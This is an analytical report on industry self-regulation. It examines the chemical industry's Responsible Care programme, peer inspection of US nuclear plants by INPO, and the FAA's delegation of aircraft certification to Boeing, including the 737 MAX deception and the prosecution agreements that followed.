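The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later challenged the method but not the overall conclusion. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they objected that firms choose whether to join, so a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was if the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut. They also distrusted the production figures in the government data, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio of its new output to its old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

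They solved this by looking at a firm's other plants. If local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be a member's plant, although nothing about that plant has changed. These differences in membership can be used to estimate the effect of membership itself, provided that cleaner technology at one plant does not spread to the others. In the final version of the study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. This result is worse for the programme than King and Lenox's, and neither study found that the programme made its members cleaner.

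### Why accidents may have been different

The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from the same two economists. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. When they used propensity score matching, which compares members' plants with outside plants that seemed equally likely to belong, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100. They calculated that even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

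Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 a year against 1.12, so any estimate of the programme's benefit depends on how many they would have had without it. The larger estimate assumes 4.31, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. It is also statistically significant only by a lenient test, and the researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The smaller estimate is easier to believe, though matching can't correct for unrecorded differences between plants.

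Cost is a plausible reason why the promise to prevent accidents might have worked when the promise to cut pollution did not. In a talk on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, and depends largely on managers paying attention. The programme encouraged this by making chief executives sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and the company may get nothing back when the law does not restrict the chemicals involved.

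Joining required little of a company with a poor record compared with what it offered. The programme's founders may have been sincere, but their promise could still attract firms that intended to do little to keep it. It is uncertain how widely this lesson applies, because the evidence comes from toxic releases at American plants under a code with no compulsory outside checks. The accident results also suggest that even this code may have helped where members had their own reasons to comply.

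### Adding outside auditors

The American association overhauled the programme in 2002 and made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Writing for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King cites a federal government report that found his research with Lenox had a direct role in the reform. King says the industry resisted at first, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining companies that fell short.

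Customers pushed in the same direction. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Nash reports that the chemical association tried to persuade the carmakers that its own programme was at least as good, but that Ford doubted its reviews and insisted on an independent auditor. A supplier that failed to satisfy Ford could lose sales, a penalty the association had never imposed.

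Certification became compulsory only for members, so researchers could compare how members and non-members changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents.

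These results suggest that adding an audit requirement may not repair a weak code, although serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. King viewed the reforms more favourably, citing research that found members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals. However, an auditor can certify that a company has a system for managing its emissions even if those emissions do not fall.

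### The industry's own evidence

When Lenox presented further findings in 2002, the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, replied that the criticism concerned a version that no longer existed. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie said the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. He also noted that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. His first point was fair, as King and Lenox's data ended in 1996, but recognition at a summit is weak evidence of how much a plant pollutes.

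The American Chemistry Council now answers critics mostly with performance figures. It reports that members' employee safety record in 2024 was more than four times better than the average for US manufacturing and almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. It also reports that serious process safety events, meaning unplanned releases of material, fell by 22% between 2017 and 2024. By its count, members' facilities have undergone more than 2,000 third-party audits since 2004.

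Its environmental figures are harder to interpret, as the table shows by comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Chemistry Council's fact sheet, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*.

| Change since 2017 | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous air pollutants | Up 2% | Down 6% |
| Sulphur oxides | Emissions down 45% | Emissions intensity down 39% |
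| Nitrogen oxides | Emissions down 19% | Emissions intensity down 15% |
| Greenhouse gases | Intensity down 14% | Intensity down 14% |

The association attributed the 2024 increase in hazardous pollutants to a 14% rise in the number of facilities reporting them. In the next edition, it switched from reporting total emissions of sulphur and nitrogen oxides to reporting emissions relative to output, which can fall while the total rises. Independent researchers have compared members' pollution with that of similar firms outside the programme, but neither edition does. The association states that it "cannot, and does not, independently verify" the data.

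Canadian companies have a better record, but the programme's effect is similarly hard to isolate. Moffet and colleagues report that members in Canada cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while output grew. New reporting rules, legal limits and a separate government scheme also applied in those years, so the whole reduction can't be credited to the programme. Canada had introduced external verification by 1994, and its association once asked a company to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public.

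### Whether the public noticed

The programme's founders wanted to win back public trust, and there is little sign that they did. The American polls that King and Lenox cite stop in 1990, too early to show any effect. In Canada, Moffet and colleagues found that the programme may have halted the steep fall in trust of the early 1980s, but the association's own polls still showed low confidence in 1999. People valued the industry's products and jobs but thought its efforts to limit risks to health and the environment were at best fair. Relations with people living near the plants did improve. Few others may have known the programme existed, since even among the American industry's own employees, 35% did not know what it was in a 1995 survey.

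Investors seem to have been more impressed. Barnett and King found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the programme was in place. It may have shrunk because members were having fewer accidents, but investors may equally have expected the programme to prevent new regulation, which would lift share prices without making plants safer.

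The association also gave outsiders a voice through a Public Advisory Panel, which it set up in 1989. About 15 unpaid members served at a time, including scientists, environmental campaigners and community organisers. In a farewell message, the American Chemistry Council Public Advisory Panel (2001) recalled helping to shape the codes and persuading the industry to accept its first external reviews. But the panel could only advise. Partridge, a philosopher who sat on it for seven years, notes in the memoir *Corporate Self-Regulation* that the association chose the members and that the panel had no research budget of its own. In Slovic's experiment, a board of local citizens that could close a nuclear plant did a great deal for trust, but this panel had no comparable power.

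Partridge was impressed by many plant managers and by water outflows clean enough to feed wildlife reserves. But Partridge also describes an association that lost interest in its critics, holding fewer meetings from 1997 and presenting policies it had already settled. The association disbanded the panel as part of what it called a restructuring of its public dialogue, and the successor body no longer existed by 2006. Partridge suspects that the election of a friendlier government in 2000 had made the panel less useful, but admits in the memoir that this is speculation. The remaining panels are local, and the association's *Responsible Care Overview* puts their number at nearly 230 around the country.

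The panel complained most persistently about lobbying, which it said had "too often been at odds" with the programme's ethic. This tension was still present in March 2025, when the American Chemistry Council and a fuel and petrochemical trade association wrote to the Environmental Protection Agency about a possible presidential exemption from a rule on hazardous air pollutants from chemical plants. They had already petitioned the agency to reconsider the rule. Such lobbying breaks no clear promise, because members committed only to take part in creating "responsible laws, regulations and standards", without specifying which ones.

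## Peer inspection in the US nuclear power industry

American nuclear operators keep their safety inspections separate from their lobbying. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, inspects every commercial nuclear power plant in the country. It does not promote nuclear power to the public or legislators because that would undermine its objectivity and credibility, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Unlike Responsible Care in its early years, INPO had outsiders who could penalize a failing member, which helps explain why people have proposed a similar body for AI.

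The utilities founded INPO after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough. It wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. In their *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, the utilities proposed a body that would set benchmarks for the whole industry and evaluate plants independently.

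Each company's survival depended on how the others ran their reactors. Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public and Congress against every plant. It could also have cost every operator money, because the Price-Anderson Act makes operators share liability for a large accident at any one plant. The commentator Devanney calls this a "suicide pact". In the book *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the same dependence, Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation.

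Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but a careless company could go unnoticed among more than a hundred members or stay outside the programme. INPO had only 27 members in 2007, and every company that operated a nuclear plant had belonged from the start.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO has no legal authority over its members, so it relies on escalating pressure. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. The team includes INPO staff and people who run reactors for other utilities. In 2006, utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. The team watches crews at work and in the training simulator, then compares what it sees with objectives that INPO and the industry wrote together, many of which are stricter than the government's rules.

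INPO then gives the company's chief executive a written report and a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the plant's safety margin is "substantially reduced"). It began assessing overall performance this way in 1983. INPO also shares the ratings with other chief executives, who would suffer too if the company had an accident, so a poor rating can embarrass the company in front of them. Managers can dismiss a government inspector as someone who has never run a plant, but a team of experienced operators is harder to dismiss.

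If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which could make it hard for the company to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

INPO's evaluations also affect insurance when there is no suspension. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities sponsor, uses them to judge whether a plant is insurable. It covers the utilities' own losses, including damage to plants and part of the cost of replacement electricity when a reactor is out of action. GAO found that the insurers who cover nuclear companies' liability to other people did not receive the evaluations.

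INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can fine their operators or shut the reactors down. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a company to report, INPO must make sure the NRC is told. NRC inspectors read INPO's evaluations at the plant but may not take copies or base enforcement on them.

The NRC soon trusted INPO enough to do fewer special inspections of plant management itself. It had raised the number of these inspections from three in 1979 to ten in 1981, but then cut it to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations that NRC staff considered more thorough. By 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

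### Three years of resistance at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which had two working reactors, was a test of whether INPO could discipline a member that did not want to change. Its operator, Philadelphia Electric, resisted for three years. The details come from private INPO letters that the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that performance at the plant was declining. They told the chief executive, Lee Everett, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront people about poor work. The evaluators returned a year later, sooner than normal, and listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of which concerned how people did their jobs. INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating, which only three of the 44 other plants it had evaluated in the meantime had received.

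Philadelphia Electric's managers came to the closing meeting ready to challenge individual findings and won on four or five. INPO's president, Zack Pate, complained to Everett that his staff were using their knowledge to defend the status quo. Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting. He accepted that the plant needed significant improvement and said his team had raised the disputed points to help INPO improve its inspections.

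When INPO checked progress in April 1986, its visitors saw a technical adviser kick an operator behind the knee while the operator was controlling a running reactor. Neither of the two supervisors responsible for the room reprimanded the adviser. The NRC was not much more successful. In June it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, according to NRC records, and in November its chairman met Everett privately to express concern.

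INPO's next evaluation, in October 1986, raised the rating to 4. At about that time, operators were falling asleep in the control room. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that this had gone on for at least five months when the NRC ordered the plant to close on 31 March 1987. Neither INPO nor the NRC's inspectors had discovered it. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make the shifts more professional. They reported what they saw to management and, when nothing improved, told the NRC.

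Even then the company's leaders blamed the plant and its operators. Their recovery plan required operators to undergo psychological assessment, and Pate predicted they would ask why their managers did not need it too. In August 1987 he warned a committee of the company's board that the plan might win the NRC's approval without leading to lasting change. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. At the closing meeting in October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

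In a letter to the board committee on 11 January 1988, Pate called the conduct of the shifts "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert reports that Austin resigned on 3 February, after the letter became public. On 7 March the company announced a new president, a new head of nuclear operations and Everett's coming retirement, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

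INPO had identified the failure of management more than two years before the NRC closed the plant in March 1987, but could not make the company correct it. Ignoring INPO had few consequences for the company until the closure, which cost it about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That figure includes the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history.

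But the executives kept their jobs for another ten months after the closure. They left after Pate had gone over their heads and the letter had become public. The NRC had also rejected their explanation by then, so their departure was not due to INPO alone. The new chief executive told the agency in April 1988 that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988). The reactors restarted in May and December 1989.

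INPO struggled to change Commonwealth Edison, as it had Philadelphia Electric. Commonwealth Edison ran the country's largest group of nuclear plants. Nuclear Engineering International describes a later report in which INPO concluded that the company's nuclear programme "has never run well".

### Safer plants, but with no comparison group

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began its work. The table shows INPO's own figures from 2007.

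| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | One-seventh of the 1980s level |
| Industrial accident rate | High | One-seventh of the 1980s level |

Fewer emergency shutdowns probably mean fewer chances for something to go badly wrong. But none of these figures directly measures the risk of a meltdown, and a plant can produce more electricity by postponing repairs.

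The accident record is even harder to interpret. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2009) that radiation from American commercial plants had not injured any member of the public in over 50 years. More than 20 of those years were before INPO existed. The country has had no meltdown since 1979, but meltdowns should be rare even at mediocre plants. About 100 reactors running for some 45 years gives 4,500 reactor-years, and if p is the yearly chance of a meltdown at one reactor, then:

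chance of no meltdowns = e^(−4,500 × p)

The chance of no meltdown over the whole period would be 41% if p were 1 in 5,000 and 91% if p were 1 in 50,000. A record with no meltdowns is therefore compatible with risks that differ by a factor of ten.

INPO's contribution to the improvement is also hard to isolate. Every nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, as there are for Responsible Care. The NRC also tightened its oversight over the same years. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) links safer plants to the end of the favourable political and regulatory treatment the industry had received since 1954. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

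Technology and experience improved as well. INPO acknowledges that utilities replaced steam generators, whose leaking tubes had caused several serious incidents in the early 1980s. INPO may also have sped up learning by circulating reports of one plant's mistakes to all the others, so the effects of its work and of the plants' growing experience overlap. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit".

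### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had seeped through the cracks and left boric acid, which had eaten through more than six inches of steel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that the workers found the hole by chance, and that only a thin stainless steel liner, which was not designed for the purpose, was still holding back the pressure.

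The leak had gone unchecked for more than four years, according to EHS Today. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to prevent it. There had been plenty of warning. Filters had become clogged with acid and corrosion particles, according to Argonne National Laboratory, and in 2000 an NRC inspector at the plant had been shown a picture of rust and acid on the lid, which GAO (2004) reproduces.

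INPO's teams visited plants about every two years, so they had probably been to Davis-Besse twice while acid was corroding its reactor vessel head. In 2007 INPO wrote that it had not given any plant a 5, the rating for a substantially reduced safety margin, for over a decade. Davis-Besse therefore did not receive a 5, even though the corrosion had substantially reduced its safety margin.

One reason may be that INPO concentrated on management and behaviour. The NRC had inspected management at the same plant, Davis-Besse, in 1984 and, according to GAO's 1991 review, failed to detect the potential for a series of equipment failures that soon followed. In response, the NRC began examining the hardware of selected safety systems in depth. INPO started its own detailed visits on leaks and corrosion in this type of reactor in 2003, after the hole had appeared.

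Inspectors from the same industry may also share its blind spots. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), INPO blamed the damage at Davis-Besse on putting production ahead of safety, in a confidential analysis leaked to the New York Times, and warned that the problem could be more widespread. Visiting peers whose own companies were under pressure to keep reactors running might not have found the plant's priorities unusual. INPO did respond firmly afterwards. It had managers at every American plant study the case, and in 2004 it helped produce safety culture principles that it then used in evaluations.

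### The argument over secret evaluations

INPO and its members keep evaluation reports confidential, so people living near a plant cannot find out how it scored. INPO's officials told GAO that operators speak more openly about mistakes when their words will not be made public. Because INPO judges plants against a standard of excellence, they said, publishing every shortfall could make a safe plant look dangerous. They also said that a company that expected public criticism would defend itself and aim only to satisfy the rules.

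A court case tested the first argument. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for INPO's reports analysing safety incidents. The reasons for keeping these reports private were similar to those for plant evaluations. According to Jackson (1990), in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, the group replied that utilities already had to publish reports of incidents, including human errors, and that nobody disputed that those were truthful. It also argued that workers had more to fear from their employers, who received INPO's reports, than from the public, and that the NRC could use its legal powers to obtain the information.

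Judge Jackson thought nobody could settle in advance whether openness would reduce candour. He sided with INPO and the NRC mainly because INPO would otherwise stop sharing its reports voluntarily, which would damage a useful working relationship. The appeals court also ruled for INPO, by seven votes to four, but on broader grounds. Buckley (1992) wrote for the majority in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* that information a company gives the government voluntarily stays confidential if the company would not normally publish it. Under this test, the majority did not have to find that publication would make anyone less candid.

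Secrecy has sometimes left the public less informed. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. These were a small share of the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, and the basic facts of the incidents were often available elsewhere. GAO still recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

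Public Citizen later obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the problems INPO found, and only 13 of 35 problems with training and qualifications. An NRC spokesman replied that INPO's list is longer because INPO also looks at matters beyond safety. That plausibly explains some of the gap, but the training of reactor operators clearly bears on safety.

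The Peach Bottom case weakens INPO's claim that privacy keeps companies from becoming defensive. Philadelphia Electric's managers disputed findings privately for three years, and the top executives left only after INPO's criticism became public. But INPO's letters were unusually blunt, and Pate might have written more cautiously for publication. The argument that privacy encourages candour is stronger for interviews with workers than for a plant's overall rating. INPO could publish the ratings and keep the interviews private, although companies would then have more reason to dispute every rating.

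### Whether the public was relying on INPO

Probably few people trusted nuclear power because of INPO. The publisher of Rees's book describes INPO as "a little-known organization", and it publishes no ratings that could reassure the public. When Davis-Besse damaged public trust, critics complained about the government. *Davis-Besse* (2003), a presentation by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, argued that weak oversight had eroded trust in the NRC's decisions. Some people who knew about INPO saw it as a reason for suspicion. Walsh, who co-chaired a campaign to close a nuclear plant, objected that an industry group had become the watchdog and was eliminating the public scrutiny guaranteed by law.

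INPO mattered more to people who could see its work or results. Insurers used its evaluations, the NRC adjusted its own inspections based on them, and chief executives could learn which colleagues were putting them all at risk. INPO may also have supported public trust indirectly, if its inspections prevented accidents that would have destroyed that trust.

Several nuclear startups are reluctant to join INPO, Camacho (2026) reported in April in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. TerraPower, which develops advanced reactors, has joined. If others build reactors without joining, the established operators will share the consequences of any accident at plants their inspectors cannot enter.

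## Boeing and the delegation of aircraft safety approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates more to manufacturers than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did to INPO, which it never let license a reactor. Boeing employees can issue the government's certificate that a new Boeing plane is safe to fly. The FAA took this power away for the 737 MAX after two of the jets crashed, and returned it in stages between September 2025 and July 2026. Over the same years, Boeing made a formal promise to federal prosecutors, who later found that Boeing had broken it.

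### Company employees who act for the regulator

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate as it leaves the factory. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets approved companies do much of the checking for both and issue some certificates themselves. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit for this work as an independent group that sits within the company and represents the agency.

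The usual argument for delegation is that manufacturers know their aircraft best and that the FAA could never employ enough people to check everything. The agency also wants its inspectors to spend their time in the factory rather than on final paperwork. When it returned some authority to Boeing, the FAA (2025) said this would free more inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check whether employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

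The FAA still decides whether to approve a new design and can choose which parts of the work to examine itself. It approved the smallest version of the MAX, the MAX-7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical areas, and had required design changes where necessary.

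### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The 737 MAX was an update of an older jet, with new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the plane might be about to stall, MCAS could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. An FAA office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, had to decide how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need.

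Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The FAA therefore based the training requirement on incomplete and inaccurate information. Boeing avoided the cost of full simulator training, which it had estimated at $243.6 million. It also did not tell airlines and pilots about MCAS, OPB (2025) reports.

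A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The Fifth Circuit's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to the MCAS software, but this is only part of the explanation. Fortune (2024) reports that the Lion Air pilots did not know about the software, but that the Ethiopian pilots did and still could not control the plane. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. Boeing later made the software less powerful and had it use two sensors instead of one, according to another Fortune (2024) report. Candour from Boeing might have led to better training, but the design also needed fixing.

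The FAA had kept the decision about training for itself, so the deception was not strictly a failure of delegation, but the agency's staff still depended on Boeing for the facts. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness that MCAS now operated more widely, but this information did not reach the staff who needed it to decide on training.

Investigators also found fault with delegation. In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In 2020 a House committee criticised these employees' conflict of interest, and Congress then passed a law against interfering with their work.

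### A promise to prosecutors, and a fine equal to the saving

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. The *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* required Boeing to strengthen its programme for preventing fraud, report any new evidence of fraud and pay $2.51 billion. Boeing signed this contract under threat of trial, so it should have bound the company more tightly than a voluntary commitment.

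Prosecutors did not ask for an independent monitor. They reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it and that Boeing was already improving its controls. The first two points later looked weaker. A jury acquitted one of the technical pilots, whose main defence was that he was a scapegoat for a wider failure of Boeing's culture. Boeing already had a criminal conviction from 1989, a non-prosecution agreement from 2006 and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality.

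Boeing's fine was $243.6 million, exactly what it had saved on simulator training. A fine of that size can't make a promise credible on its own, because even a company certain of being caught would lose nothing by breaking its promise.

Boeing's other payments make deception somewhat less profitable. Of the total, $1.77 billion was compensation to airlines for the grounding of the MAX, less anything Boeing had already paid them. Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge* reports that Boeing took a charge of $743.6 million for the settlement, which matches the fine plus $500 million for the victims' families. At that loss, deception pays only if the chance of being caught is below 33% (243.6 / 743.6). But Boeing owed the $500 million because planes had crashed. If the deception had come to light without a crash, the fine might have been most of its loss.

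The grounding cost Boeing far more than the fine. Losses of that size give any manufacturer a strong reason to avoid crashes, but less reason to be candid with a regulator when managers believe the plane is safe.

### The door plug and the broken agreement

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the panel for repairs and not properly refitted the four bolts that secure it. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found gaps in Boeing's quality checks and ineffective FAA oversight of how Boeing removed and reinstalled parts.

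Until then, prosecutors had seemed likely to drop the charge. In May 2024 they announced that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme and to connect it with safety and quality work. The door plug itself was not the breach. The Edge Malaysia reports that the reasons included potentially risky work in the factories and incomplete or inaccurate aircraft records.

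The department then negotiated two more agreements. JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024) describes the first, under which Boeing would have pleaded guilty. The table compares the terms of all three agreements.

| | Deferred prosecution, January 2021 | Guilty plea, July 2024 | Non-prosecution, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No, if Boeing complied | Yes | No, if Boeing complies |
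| Fine | $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million |
| Spending on compliance and safety | No minimum among the payments | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |
| Who checks | Boeing reports to prosecutors | An independent monitor | A consultant Boeing chooses |
| Result | Prosecutors found a breach | Judge rejected it | In force |

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the guilty plea in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. The 2025 agreement gave Boeing more control, since it picks the consultant itself. Only about a fifth of the agreement's $1.1 billion, which the Fifth Circuit describes as fines, was a new fine. Most of the rest was compensation for the victims' families ($444.5 million) and money Boeing must spend on its own programmes, counted from July 2024.

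Prosecutors argued that the agreement guaranteed a result in a difficult case. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) credits Boeing with meaningful improvements and relies on the FAA's promise to continue overseeing the company closely. Some of the crash victims' families supported the agreement.

In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), O'Connor called the claimed risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession. He also wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of the flying public. He still dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, because appeals court precedent does not let a judge refuse merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest.

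### Who else could hold Boeing to its word

Nobody outside the Justice Department has been able to enforce the promise. A court found in 2023 that the department had violated the families' right to confer before it signed the 2021 agreement, but said it could not review the terms. The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit called their challenge premature. In March 2026 it held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from the agreement. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had first called the challenge "premature" and then treated it as too late. In May the Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

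Shareholders have not had much more success. In July 2026 a federal appeals court stopped investors from suing as a single class over claims that Boeing had overstated its commitment to safety before the door-plug failure, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The ruling did not clear Boeing, but individual suits are a smaller threat than a class action. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that in August a Delaware court dismissed a suit seeking to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the failure.

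### How the FAA returned Boeing's authority

The FAA withdrew specific powers and returned them one at a time, and it never cancelled Boeing's status as a delegated organisation.

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Stops Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Stops it from issuing them for the 787, because of production quality problems |
| Early 2024 | Limits 737 MAX production to 38 a month after the door-plug failure |
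| June 2025 | Renews Boeing's delegated status for three years |
| 29 September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 jets, in alternate weeks with the FAA |
| 20 July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 jets |

By the summer of 2026, the FAA had also raised the production limit to 47 a month, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

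Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates in alternating weeks, so the FAA could compare the results directly. Over eight months, it saw similar production quality findings whether Boeing or the FAA issued them. This is better evidence than a promise, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so it had good reason to be careful. The findings could also be similar because Boeing and the FAA were missing the same faults.

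The door plug suggests this does happen. The FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate itself since 2019, so its own staff had cleared the Alaska Airlines jet. Someone inspecting a finished aircraft is unlikely to spot missing bolts behind a cabin wall. That supports the FAA's case for moving inspectors to earlier stages of production. It also means that taking back the certificates had protected passengers less than it seemed to.

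Moving inspectors into the factory helps only if they find problems there. In October 2024 the transport department's internal watchdog judged that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective (DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). The FAA's audits were not thorough enough to catch important defects on the production line, according to Reuters' *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production*. The FAA accepted all 16 of the watchdog's recommendations.

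In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the door-plug failure. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Two weeks later the FAA announced the alternating weeks. Insurance Business' *Boeing has quietly paid its $3.1 million FAA over multiple quality variations* (2026) reports that Boeing has since paid the fine. The member's refusal suggests that the delegated unit can work as intended, but $3.1 million is a small penalty for a company of Boeing's size.

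Scrutiny continued after the FAA restored full authority. In November 2026 the watchdog opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. The audit will also examine the FAA's revised method for assessing risk, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* on the German trade site airliners.de. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported the same month, in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, that Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before delivering jets from a new 737 production line.

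### Airlines, passengers and foreign regulators

Foreign regulators changed their behaviour most visibly. They had usually followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft, but China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, European regulators did so a day later, and the FAA a day after that. European regulators then assessed the redesigned jet themselves and cleared it about two months after the FAA did.

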